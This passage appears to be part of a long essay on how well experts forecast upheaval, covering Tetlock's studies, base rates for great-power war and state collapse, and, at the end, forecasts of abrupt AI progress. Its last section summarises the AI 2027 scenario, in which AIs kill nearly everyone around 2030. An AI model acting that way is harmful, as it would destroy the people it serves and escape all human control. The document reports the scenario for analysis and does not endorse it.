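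A typical question had three possible answers, such as whether a governing party would gain strength, hold its position or lose ground at the next election. Experts answered by dividing ten points among the three. Jason Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock scored the forecasts on calibration and on discrimination, which means giving high probabilities to what happens and low ones to what doesn't. He compared the experts with an imaginary dart-throwing chimpanzee, which gives each answer a one-in-three chance, and with simple rules that always predict more of the same.

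Most of the experts had doctorates, and they averaged twelve years of experience in their fields. They did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple forecasting rules, while formal statistical models did best. Experts forecasting in their own fields did about as well as professionals from other fields, and access to classified information made no difference. The experts were also far too confident. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that 15% of the events they had called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of those they had called certain did not.

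According to Steve LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, experts also tended to give too much probability to change and too little to the status quo, and specialists did this more than people from other fields. This is compatible with the 15% figure, because someone can overestimate most small risks and still be wrong to call some of them zero.

### Did experts do no better than a chimp?

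Tetlock found that the average expert did little better than guessing on many, but not all, of his questions. Experts beat chance most easily on questions about the next year. Their accuracy declined on longer-range questions and came close to chance at three to five years. Newspapers reduced his book to the joke that the average expert was about as accurate as a dart-throwing chimpanzee. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner complain that people came to hear this as "all expert forecasts are useless".

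Random guessing, Tetlock's "chimp", is also harder to beat than it sounds. The economist Bryan Caplan argued at Econlib (2007) that the questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". Tetlock deliberately left out "dumb questions", which would have let experts show what they knew. He also limited the chimp to a short list of sensible answers. A question about economic growth might offer below 1.75%, above 3.25%, or something in between, which ruled out absurd guesses such as a million per cent.

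Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for non-experts, did much worse than the experts. The book therefore doesn't support replacing expert opinion with public opinion, and neither do the 1980s polls on world war. When some people cited the book as a reason to ignore economists' warnings about Brexit, Tetlock called that a "somewhat dangerous misreading" in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*.

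Even if Caplan's objection is right, the experts still did worse than the simple rules, which are the fairer comparison. But those rules are poorly suited to predicting collapse. A rule that always predicts more of the same would have been right about the Soviet Union's survival every year from 1922 to 1990, and would have given no warning in 1991.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock found a large difference in accuracy between two kinds of forecasters. He called them hedgehogs and foxes, after an ancient Greek line quoted by Isaiah Berlin: "the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing". Hedgehogs explained most events with a single theory and often called outcomes certain or impossible. Foxes combined ideas from many sources, doubted grand theories, and said "however" more often than "moreover". As a group, hedgehogs did worse than random guessing. Foxes did better than random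 guessing, and sometimes slightly better than the simple rules. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that the best foxes' predictions explained 20% of the variation in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs' less than 7%.

The content of the theory mattered much less. Some hedgehogs thought the world was running out of everything and others expected endless abundance, according to the passages in Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*. Because their theories contradicted one another, only a few could have been right, which undermines one of the hedgehogs' main defences, that they understood long-run trends and Tetlock hadn't waited long enough. They also did especially badly on long-range questions in their own specialities.

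Foxes also learned more from mistakes. Tetlock asked experts in advance how likely an outcome was if their own view of the world was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Bayes' rule then gives how much the outcome should change their confidence in their own view. After a failed prediction, foxes made 59% of that change and hedgehogs 19%. After a successful one, however, hedgehogs made 80% of it and foxes 60%.

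Experts whose forecasts had failed often said that the event had nearly happened, that they were right but early, or that they had made "the right mistake" because it is better to be safe than sorry. Gordon Chang claimed to be right but early when he said he was only a year out on China. Tetlock tried giving hedgehogs credit for near misses and for erring on the safe side, but only implausibly generous adjustments closed the gap with the foxes. Almost none of the experts made the same allowances for rivals who had predicted something that didn't happen.

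Foxes scored better partly because hedgehogs predicted too much change. Foxes more often expected modest change or none, which is usually right, so their scores don't show that they were better at foreseeing a real upheaval.

### Twenty-five years later

Most of Tetlock's questions closed within five years, but he also asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 about events up to twenty-five years away. Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers after the last deadline passed in 2022. Both groups forecast which countries would openly become nuclear powers, confirmed by a nuclear test. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and changes to borders between states.

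Four people in the first group and eleven in the second counted as experts on nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons. Nine of the 34 counted as experts on borders and secession. The table compares their average Brier scores with those of two simple rules, always predicting "no change" and always predicting the base rate. The base-rate rule had an unfair advantage because it used how often these events actually happened, which nobody knew in 1988 or 1997.

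| | Experts | Non-experts | "No change" | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| **Proliferation, all** | **0.034** | **0.057** | **0.08** | **0.07** |
| Borders and secession, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders and secession, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
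| Borders and secession, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| **Borders and secession, all** | **0.097** | **0.092** | **0.15** | **0.13** |

Experts were clearly better than non-experts at forecasting nuclear proliferation, with lower rates of both false alarms and misses. When experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time (15 of 66 forecasts), compared with 45% for non-experts (37 of 83). For forecasts below 50%, experts were wrong 2% of the time and non-experts 4%.

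Experts outperformed non-experts in forecasts for several individual countries. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report that experts on average gave India, Pakistan and North Korea a 71 to 75% chance of becoming declared nuclear powers within twenty-five years, compared with 51 to 54% from non-experts. Experts also gave lower probabilities than non-experts to Iraq (37% against 49%) and Saudi Arabia (6% against 14%), which never built a bomb. The experts' worst error was giving Iran a 52% chance.

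Etel Solingen, a political scientist who commented on the study, suggested that non-experts had reasoned too simply. They may have assumed that any state with dangerous neighbours and enough engineers would eventually want a bomb, and overlooked domestic politics and sanctions. The forecasts mostly fit her suggestion. Non-experts gave higher probabilities than experts for six of the eight countries where that reasoning would mislead, though usually by only a few percentage points. John F. Kennedy's warnings rested on a similar mistake.

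Experts were no better than non-experts at forecasting border changes and secessions. Both groups did better than the simple rules, but at twenty-five years they barely beat the base rate. Their forecasts were too low by about two percentage points on average. They underestimated the chance of changes between Russia and Ukraine, Russia and Georgia, and Serbia and Kosovo, among others. When a border changed or a region seceded within the twenty-five years, experts had on average given it a 37% chance and non-experts 41%.

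Daniel Treisman, another commentator, attributed the difference to how regular the causes are. Every country that builds a bomb needs nuclear material, the technology to use it, and leaders who think the bomb is worth building, so a specialist can check each requirement. Borders change for many reasons, so someone who understands secession in Quebec may know little about Sudan.

The collapse of a superpower is much more like secession than like building a bomb, and the 1997 questions included secession from Russia. So neither these results nor Western experts' record on the Soviet Union gives much reason to expect specialists to predict better than informed outsiders whether Russia will break up.

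The study's 1988 group answered no questions about borders, so its members had no chance to predict or miss the Soviet break-up three years later. The study's list of possible nuclear powers also left out Ukraine and Kazakhstan, because neither was yet an independent state. By the end of 1991 both had Soviet warheads on their soil. A scored study can only measure how well people answer the questions they are given, and before an upheaval it may not occur to anyone to ask the right ones.

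### Scoring a war that didn't happen

In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. No one had done so by 2022, so the outcomes for the first two rows of this table are known. The last two columns give the averages as a constant yearly risk.

| Nuclear war within | Experts | Non-experts | Experts, per year | Non-experts, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
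| 10 years | 5% | 13% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The experts' average forecasts are close to what a constant yearly risk would produce. The non-experts seem to have started with a high estimate for the shortest period and then added too little for longer ones, a common mistake with cumulative risk. The two groups agree for 2047 and later, so the experts' better record on proliferation doesn't help in choosing between the groups' longer forecasts.

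Since there was no war, the lower forecasts scored better. Averaged over the first two periods, the experts' Brier score was 0.01 and the non-experts' was 0.06, where lower is better. Tetlock and colleagues also calculated that if someone had used a nuclear weapon between 1997 and 2007, the experts would have done worse than the non-experts, with a Brier score of 0.85 to 0.73. The gap in log scores would have been wider, at 3.21 to 2.63, so Tetlock and colleagues suggest using log scores for forecasts of catastrophe.

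They made similar changes to the outcomes of the other questions. If Iran had built a bomb by 2022, the experts' lead on proliferation would have grown slightly. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed, everyone's scores would have been much worse, and the experts would still have led, but by less. If Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had broken away, experts on borders would still have had no clear advantage. The proliferation finding therefore looks fairly robust, unlike the finding on nuclear war, which depends entirely on one outcome.

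The same caution applies to people's opinions of deterrence. Those who thought it more robust forecast nuclear war more accurately, with a correlation of about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. So did those who thought the Cold War had brought fewer close calls. But people who trusted deterrence naturally gave war a lower probability, and after twenty-five years without a nuclear war, any lower probability gets a better score. The correlation shows who did better over one period, not that deterrence is robust. Oddly, the proliferation experts trusted deterrence no more than anyone else.

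Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's faults. It was small and relied on people's own descriptions of their expertise. The forecasters had about an hour for the nuclear questions, or roughly a minute per country. They also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so someone who thought the risk of nuclear war was 3% had to write zero. Zeros made up 65% of all answers on proliferation and borders.

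Other results are weaker than they look. A decision-maker who acted whenever an expert's five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of cases of proliferation and reacted to only 4% of non-cases. But Pakistan was the only country that went nuclear within five years of being asked about, so the 82% means only that nine of eleven experts gave Pakistan at least a 30% chance. The main statistical test also counts forecasts about the same country at five, ten and twenty-five years as separate evidence, though they overlap heavily.

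Proliferation experts also did better on the three countries that built bombs, and on a longer list of hard cases that included Iran, Iraq and Libya, so they didn't look good only because many of the questions were easy. A stronger objection is that Tetlock chose slow-moving subjects precisely because they gave forecasters a chance. The results are good evidence that long-range forecasting skill is possible, but we can't infer much from them about how common it is.

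### One right call and five false alarms

Drawing partly on *The Wall Street Journal*'s surveys of professional forecasters, Denrell and Fang found that people who correctly predicted an extreme event tended to have worse records overall. "People who make these bold predictions tend to overestimate how likely extreme events are," Fang explained (NYU Stern, *Prof. Christina Fang's research on the prediction of extreme events is mentioned*).

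Suppose one of twenty unstable governments falls. A steady forecaster had given each a 5% chance of falling. A bold one had given six of them, including the one that fell, an 80% chance and had ruled out collapse in the other fourteen.

| | Steady forecaster | Bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score on the government that fell | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| On each of the five false alarms | 0.0025 | 0.64 |
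| On each of the other fourteen | 0.0025 | 0 |
| **Average over all twenty** | **0.048** | **0.162** |

The bold forecaster's average is more than three times as bad as the steady forecaster's, but she looks better to anyone who considers only the government that fell. If she had given only one false alarm, her average would have been 0.034, better than the steady forecaster's. With two, it would have been 0.066. By the log score, she would still have done better with two false alarms, but not with three. A bold forecaster can therefore have real insight if she gives few false alarms. Todd and Galtung were right about the Soviet Union but wrong about America, so each gave at least one false alarm.

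Denrell and Fang's evidence from professional forecasters covers only mid-2002 to mid-2005, and a trader writing on Daily Speculations asked why they hadn't used more years. Three years of economic forecasts are a weak basis for claims about revolutions, although their argument also rests on a model and experiments. In *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), Denrell said that conventional forecasters are the most accurate overall, while contrarians become known for the predictions they get right. He added that a firm that has one lucky year can start the next with an advantage. A pundit who makes one lucky call may similarly get a bigger audience for the next one.

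### Fame and alarm

Tetlock found that "experts in demand" with the media were more overconfident than colleagues who lived "far from the limelight" (quoted in Menand, *Everybody's an Expert*). This correlation may arise because fame makes people overconfident, but also because producers and editors prefer guests who sound certain, and hedgehogs sound more certain than foxes. Either way, the predictions of collapse that most people hear probably come disproportionately from overconfident forecasters.

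Famous forecasters also have little reason to let anyone score them. Tetlock and Gardner point out in *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It* that everyone expects a well-known pundit to beat ordinary volunteers in a forecasting tournament, but the pundit can realistically hope only for a tie and has a good chance of losing. Forecasters' customers often don't insist on accuracy. During the Second World War the economist Kenneth Arrow, then a young US Army statistician, told his superiors that the Army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless. He was told that the commanding general knew this but needed them "for planning purposes".

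The effect of incentives to sound the alarm is harder to determine. Tetlock and colleagues had expected proliferation experts to exaggerate the danger, but the experts overestimated it less than non-experts did. The experts' twenty-five-year forecasts added up to about 3.8 new nuclear powers, and there were three. But Senator Lugar's experts expected far too many.

The two groups answered in different years and included different people, so the contrast is only suggestive. One possible explanation is that Tetlock asked about each country separately, so people had to say which ones would build bombs, while Lugar asked for a total. Tetlock also promised anonymity, which removes much of the reward for raising an alarm. The same experts might have answered differently on television. Someone like Allison, who wanted governments to lock up bomb material, had an honourable reason to stress the danger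 in public.

Reassuring forecasts bring rewards too, through the scoring itself. Anyone who put the chance of nuclear war at zero in 1997 has a perfect score on that question so far, even if the true chance was 10%. When disaster is avoided by luck, the people who underestimated the danger will rank highest.

### The Good Judgment Project

After *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock studied whether people could learn to forecast better. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a tournament in which five teams competed on about 500 questions. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Bill Flack, a retired US Department of Agriculture employee in Nebraska, volunteered for the project and became one of its superforecasters. He answered questions such as whether any country would leave the euro in the next year.

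The superforecasters' success was not just luck. The correlation between people's accuracy in one year and the next was 0.65, and about 70% of the first year's superforecasters remained so in the second, according to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). Their mean IQ was just under 115, which is above average but not extraordinary. They were as accurate about 400 days ahead as other forecasters were 80 days ahead, Tetlock said in a class that Edge (2015) published.

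The project found that the best forecasters tended to be open-minded, revised their estimates often, and were comfortable with numbers. They also gave more weight to opposing arguments when they explained their forecasts. Teams did better than people working alone. Edge's *A Short Course in Superforecasting* describes an experiment in which the project put the top 2% of forecasters into five teams of twelve, and they stayed well ahead the next year. Tetlock and colleagues estimated that training improved accuracy by 8 to 12%, and that selecting superforecasters improved it by 25 to 40%.

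These results come from questions very different from those about collapse. Organisers chose questions with reasonable answers between 10% and 90% and deadlines more than a month but less than a year away (AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). Nuclear war in a normal year would have been too unlikely to include. Volunteers also got regular feedback, which nobody gets when forecasting the fall of superpowers. Such feedback helps to explain why weather forecasters and bridge players are so well calibrated.

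### Which traits help with rare events?

Open-mindedness should protect forecasters from the false positives of a single grand theory, but it may not help them foresee a rare event. Tetlock asked experts to break down the future of Canada into detailed scenarios, with different election results, referendums and economic conditions. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to 100%. Afterwards they added up to 158% on average, and the foxes' to 209%. When the experts then adjusted their answers to add up to 100% again, the foxes were no longer more accurate than the hedgehogs. An open-minded person who imagines many routes to collapse may start to think all of them are likely.

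Updating forecasts frequently works best when there are warning signs before a crisis. By 2011 many analysts had known for years that Tunisia and Egypt were fragile, but nobody could have known that a fruit seller's protest in December 2010 would set off revolutions. Someone who updated quickly could have recognised the danger to Egypt's government once protests had driven out Tunisia's president. Good updating might have given a year or two of warning of the Soviet collapse, as it did for some specialists and the CIA. But frequent revision doesn't guarantee accuracy, as Citigroup's shifting forecasts about Greece showed.

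Comfort with numbers probably carries over best. Forecasts for decades ahead depend on combining yearly risks correctly, and the experts on proliferation, who forecast that subject most accurately, also came closest to the right formula for combining them. But forecasters need comparable cases to estimate the yearly risk itself, and *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* calls reference classes in this field "elusive". This is also a reason to doubt that the statistical models that beat Tetlock's experts would do as well at predicting collapse.

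In the 1988 and 1997 data, averaging several people's forecasts helped more at twenty-five years, the longest range, than at five, and the average beat most individuals. The hedgehogs' average forecast was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs and about as good as the foxes' average, because the hedgehogs' extreme errors were in different directions. Averaging works only if people make different mistakes, so it would not have corrected the mistake that most Western specialists on the Soviet Union shared.

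## How often do great-power wars and changes of world order happen?

We need a base rate to judge whether a forecast of a 30% chance of collapse within a decade is alarmist. For changes of world order, that rate depends on about half a dozen events, so small decisions about what to count change it a lot.

The dates usually named are 1648, when the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War; 1713, when the Treaty of Utrecht checked French expansion; 1815, after Napoleon's defeat; 1919 and 1945, after the world wars; and 1991. To turn such a count into a probability, divide the number of events by the number of years to get a yearly rate. Then

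chance of at least one event = 1 − exp(−rate × years)

Six events in the 378 years since 1648 is a rate of 0.0159 a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one event in any decade is 1 − exp(−0.159), or about 15%. For small risks, this formula gives nearly the same answer as the earlier one for cumulative risk.

| What to count | Events | Years | Chance per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 6 | 378 | 15% |
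| All but 1648 | 5 | 378 | 12% |
| Since 1914 | 3 | 112 | 24% |
| After 1945 | 1 | 81 | 12% |
| Changes without a great-power war | 1 | 378 | 2.6% |

The second row is better than the first, because a count that starts with an event always includes at least one. The 24% has a similar flaw. People start counting in 1914 because a catastrophe began that year, and counting from 1900 would give 21%.

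The list itself is also debatable. Until 1919, it includes only European settlements. Under a strict definition of order collapse, the 1713 Peace of Utrecht hardly qualifies, since France remained a leading power. Removing it and the 1648 settlement lowers the chance to 10% a decade. Adding German unification in 1871, if one thinks it changed the order as much as Utrecht did, would raise the chance again. Even if everyone agreed on five events, that is so few that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 27% a decade.

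The formula assumes that the rate never changes and that one event doesn't make another more or less likely. The second assumption is false for 1919 and 1945, because the 1919 settlement helped cause the Second World War. It is harder to check whether the rate is constant, and scholars of war have argued about it for much of the past fifteen years.

### War between great powers

Every change on the list except 1991 followed a war among great powers. Goldstein's *Data Analysis 3* reproduces the political scientist Jack Levy's list of great powers from 1495 to 1975, with the dates each held that status. States on that list have fought each other in at least seven wars since 1815: the Crimean War, the wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870 that accompanied the unification of Italy and Germany, the two world wars, and Korea. Seven wars in 211 years imply a 28% chance of at least one such war per decade,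 or 9% if only the two world wars are counted.

The Korean War counts as a great-power war only because Levy treats China as a great power from 1949. Great powers have been at peace with one another for 73 years if that war is included, and for 81 if it is not. Levy found in *War in the Modern Great Power System* that great-power wars became less frequent over five centuries but more serious in every respect except duration.

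The psychologist Steven Pinker went further in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), arguing that nearly every kind of violence, including war, had declined, mainly because people had got better at restraining themselves. He relied heavily on the "long peace", a name the historian John Lewis Gaddis gave in 1986 to the absence of war between the superpowers.

Pinker's critics reply that a few quiet decades are normal because wars vary so much in size. Clauset (2019) illustrates this in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* by imagining that Americans' heights varied as much as the sizes of wars do, with the same average as now. 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking down a line of them would pass long runs of tiny people and might wrongly conclude that Americans were shrinking.

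Clauset, a computer scientist, used data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 to test whether the long peace since the Second World War could be due to chance. He counted the top quarter as large wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. They began every 6.2 years on average up to 1939 and every 12.8 years afterwards. He then simulated many histories in which each war kept its date but had its size drawn at random from all 95, so the risk that a war would be large never changed. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as 1940–2003. By his calculation, the postwar pattern would have to last about another hundred years to be distinguishable from chance by the usual statistical standard. Even with no large wars after 2003, this would take only a few decades less.

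On this model, a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War happens about once every 161 years, which is a 6% chance per decade. In an interview for Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset said that a model with more information, such as who was fighting and why, might let researchers reach a verdict sooner.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reached a similar conclusion from 565 conflicts over two thousand years. They found no trend in how often large wars have occurred since 1500, when records are better. Their later paper, *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, reports an average gap of 136 years between wars that killed at least ten million people, which is a 7% chance per decade. If past deaths are scaled up to today's world population, the average gap falls to 52 years and the chance rises to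 17%.

They also criticize Pinker's data. He treated the Mongol invasions, which lasted more than a century, as one event, while other historians divide them into anywhere from 12 to 55 conflicts. Combining them makes medieval wars look bigger than modern ones. They quote the English historian Henry Buckle, who made a similar argument decades before the world wars. In 1858 he wrote that war was "steadily declining", citing nearly forty years of peace before the Crimean War.

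The political scientist Bear Braumoeller objected to measuring war by deaths per head of population. He tried to separate states' willingness to fight from their opportunities to do so (National Geographic, *Study Challenges Theory Modern Nations Are Less Warlike*). He attributed apparent declines in war to luck. "Nothing has changed. And that scares the hell out of me," he told the Mershon Center (*What's preventing next world war?*). In *Only the dead* (2019), he argued that trends in war depend more on international orders, such as the one the West built after 1945, than on humane values. If he was right, the end of an order may make a great war more likely, as well as result from one.

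### What the quiet decades can show

Clare (2022) points out in *How likely is World War III?* that Braumoeller's own model gives only a 21% chance of going 77 years without a major war. He thinks this makes the long peace surprising, and that nuclear deterrence and trade are good explanations for it. The 21% figure implies a constant risk of about 2% a year, or 18% a decade. Suppose someone in 1945 had thought it equally likely that this was the true risk or that great-power war had become impossible. By now they should give the 2% risk only a 17% probability, so their estimate of the chance of such a war in the next decade should be about 3%. Few people believe that such a war is impossible, so 3% is too low, but the exercise shows that 81 years without one can lower the estimate a good deal even when they fall short of statistical significance.

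The best case for a real decline in war comes from better data. In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel point out that the database Clauset used leaves out most of the non-European world before 1914, because it counts only wars between states that Britain or France recognised. It includes no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and it omits the American Civil War. These gaps make the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was and hide any later decline.

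Spagat and colleagues used a newer list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, which does not require the combatants to have been recognised. Up to 1950, about 1.34 wars began each year. At that rate, about 82 would have begun in the next 61 years, but 49 did. The probability of so few by chance is below one in 10,000. For wars that killed more than the median of 4,178 soldiers, the equivalent probability is about 3%. For wars that killed more than roughly 30,000, the evidence of a decline is ambiguous.

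There is no such improvement for the largest wars. Spagat and colleagues count ten wars that killed more than 100,000 soldiers in the 151 years to 1950 and four in the next 61 years, or about one every fifteen years in both periods. Their sample is too small to rule out a modest decline, but it gives no reason to lower the base rate for a catastrophic war.

Researchers haven't agreed on when the change happened. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, found shifts around 1910 and 1950, and others around the 1830s and 1994. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) describes a best estimate of 1950, with 1939 and 1965 also likely. *Pi-Change* (2026) supports the long peace and found breaks at 1914 and 1939, but its method started by treating those dates as likely, so the breaks are weak independent evidence.

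By contrast, Harrison (2011) reports that the number of pairs of countries in a military dispute rose by about 2% a year between 1870 and 2001. The count includes shows of force as well as fighting, and the number of countries also grew, so the increase doesn't mean that the average pair became more hostile.

Wars of ordinary size between organised armies have probably become rarer since 1950. A reasonable starting estimate for the chance of a war on the scale of 1939–45 is about 6 or 7% per decade. Deterrence may justify a lower estimate, but the statistics alone aren't enough to determine how much lower.

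### Allison's sixteen rivalries

Graham Allison, whose forecasts of nuclear terrorism failed, also produced the best-known base rate for war between a rising power and a ruling one. He calls the danger Thucydides's Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed Sparta's war with Athens on Spartan fear of Athenian growth. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen such rivalries over the past five hundred years, twelve of which ended in war. People often quote the resulting 75% when discussing the United States and China.

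This 75% is a rate per rivalry, so comparing it with the figures above requires an assumption about how long a rivalry lasts. If a rivalry lasts fifty years and the risk is constant, 75% is equivalent to 24% a decade. With only sixteen cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 93%, even if they were a fair sample.

Allison's cases are probably not a fair sample. Hanania argues in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics* that Allison uses unclear definitions, leaves out other causes of war, and selects cases in a way that biases the result. Allison himself lists the small data set among the criticisms he expects.

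The individual cases support some of this. Portugal and Spain count as a peaceful rivalry because they divided the New World by treaty in 1494, but according to the case file they had fought for five years in the 1470s. If the case started twenty years earlier, it would count as a war. Sweden's challenge to the Hapsburgs counts as a war, but Sweden joined one that had already been going on for twelve years. The Hapsburgs are involved in three of the first four cases, and France sought Ottoman help against them, so these cases are hardly independent.

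Lebow is even more sceptical in *The Past and Future of War*. He finds no support in his data set of wars since 1648 for the theory that shifts in power cause wars, and he thinks rising and leading states fought far more often over their standing. The two most recent cases, the Soviet challenge to the United States and Germany's rise within Europe after 1990, both passed without war, and they may be more relevant to China and America than the other fourteen. If each had a 75% chance of war, the chance that both would pass peacefully was about 6%. This suggests that something changed after 1945, or that the German case should not have been on the list.

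### How often states disappear

Half the countries on a map from 1816 no longer exist, according to the publisher's summary of political scientist Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2008). If the risk was constant from 1816 to 2008, each country had about a 0.36% chance of disappearing in a given year, or 3.5% in a given decade.

That average covers two very different periods. *State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004) found that conquest and occupation almost stopped ending states after 1945. It also found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were much more likely to die than other states. A state's power made little clear difference to its survival, so forecasters shouldn't assume that strength alone makes a state safe.

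Leaving aside short-lived unions, the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia are the only states that have dissolved completely since 1945. The world had about 150 states on average over that period, so this is three cases in about 12,000 years of statehood, or 0.25% per state per decade. Including countries that lost a large region but survived, such as Pakistan in 1971 and Sudan in 2011, would more than double the rate.

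The older figures depend on what counted as a state. Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths have compiled a broader list for the nineteenth century, which includes Dagestan (1834–59) and Herat (1829–63). The Asian Review of Books' *Before Colonization* notes that many states on the list disappeared and later re-emerged, as Korea and Cambodia did. Czechoslovakia also disappeared and re-emerged, then disappeared again.

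### Events that have never happened

No two nuclear powers have fired nuclear weapons at each other, so dividing events by years gives a rate of zero. Laplace's rule of succession, applied earlier to waves of declinism, avoids that answer. It starts by treating every possible yearly chance, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. After s events in n years, the estimate for the next year is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

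and if nothing has happened so far, the chance of at least one event in the next m years is m / (n + m + 1).

The world has had at least two nuclear powers for 77 years, since the first Soviet test in August 1949. The rule gives a 1/79 (1.3%) chance of nuclear war in the next year and a 10/88 (11%) chance in the next decade. These are close to the higher estimates from updating on the years without nuclear war.

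The starting assumption is strange because it implies a 50% chance of a nuclear exchange in the first year. A common alternative, which starts with more weight on very small and very large chances, lowers the estimate for next year to 0.6%. The rule also leaves out everything we know about the countries involved. Britain and France have both had the bomb since 1960, so the rule gives a 1.5% chance of nuclear war between them next year. That is higher than its estimate for all pairs of nuclear powers combined, which is impossible because those pairs include Britain and France.

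Laplace's rule gives a different answer again if we count crises instead of years. Nuclear powers have clashed directly at least four times: China and the Soviet Union in 1969, and India and Pakistan in 1999, 2019 and 2025. None of these four clashes led to a nuclear exchange, so the rule gives a one-in-six chance that the next one will. I would use the rule only to check claims that something can't happen because it never has.

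### One event, five base rates

Every event belongs to many reference classes, and arithmetic can't determine which one to use. One example is the break-up of Russia within ten years, which 36% of the Atlantic Council's latest respondents expect.

| Reference class | Record | Chance per decade |
|---|---|---|
| All states since 1945 | 3 dissolved in about 12,000 state-years | 0.25% |
| Nuclear-armed states | 1 dissolved in about 520 state-years | 2% |
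| Countries on the 1816 map | Half gone by 2008 | 3.5% |
| The Russian state since 1721 | Broke up in 1917–18 and 1991 | 6% |
| The Russian state since 1900 | The same two break-ups | 15% |

The highest of these figures is about sixty times the lowest, and each is defensible. The first class has the most data, but most of its members are small countries with little in common with Russia. The cases in the last class are the most like Russia, but there are only two, and starting the count in 1900 more than doubles the rate without adding a case.

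One sensible approach is to start with the rates for the broad classes and raise the estimate for specific reasons, such as a long war, an ageing ruler or regions with their own national identities. Russia has all three, so a forecast above 3.5% seems reasonable to me. A forecast of 40% is well above every rate in the table, and anyone who makes it should be able to explain why Russia is so much more fragile now than in an average decade since 1900.

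### How often do people predict collapse?

In a few cases, we can compare these rates with the chances people gave at the time. At the end of 1983, the median American put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more, at least five times the 9% base rate calculated from the two world wars since 1815. The RAND panel of 1964 put it at 10%, almost exactly the base rate.

No such figure exists for published predictions, because collections of them leave out most forecasts of no change. Most of the scholars who expected China to carry on without collapsing probably never wrote that down as a forecast, since predictions of no collapse attract little interest.

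Even bold predictions are hard to count. Forecasters borrow from one another, as those who warned of nuclear terrorism did. Many warnings have no deadline, so it isn't clear which decade to put them in. Searching old newspapers for the word "collapse" will also turn up more uses in later years because more text survives from those years.

A researcher could do better by sampling every year in the same way, such as by taking all the articles in *Foreign Affairs* since 1945, and recording forecasts of continuity as well as upheaval. The sample would still reflect what editors chose to print, and editors have commercial reasons to prefer forecasts of upheaval.

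## How have forecasts about AI fared, and what upheaval is now predicted?

Forecasts about AI can concern capability, meaning what the systems can do, or effects on jobs, output and power. The two kinds need separate scores, because a system can pass a test years before it changes an industry. A prediction that AI will abruptly upset the world order involves both. The systems would have to become very powerful soon, and a state or company would have to use them to gain power over others before those others caught up.

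### Claims of an abrupt change

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the fullest cases for upheaval from AI in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series. He called it "strikingly plausible" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, would exist by 2027. He reached that date by extending trends. The computing power used to train leading models was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were adding roughly as much again. He argued that automated researchers could then make a decade of progress on algorithms in a year or less and produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He thought a lead of a year or two could be as decisive in war as American technology was against Iraq in 1991, and he expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

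In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, which tells a similar story month by month. In March 2027 an American company builds an AI that codes better than its best engineers. By the end of the year the company has superintelligence, and China, which has stolen one of its models, is racing to keep up. The story ends either with the AIs killing nearly everyone around 2030 or with a small American committee controlling the most powerful systems in the world.

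*AI 2027* is a scenario, so its dates are not its authors' forecasts. Eli Lifland, a co-author, told the podcast AXRP (2026) that they had wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. Its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when they started writing. Newspapers later reported changes in the authors' estimates as a delay to the apocalypse. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained of substantial errors in the coverage.

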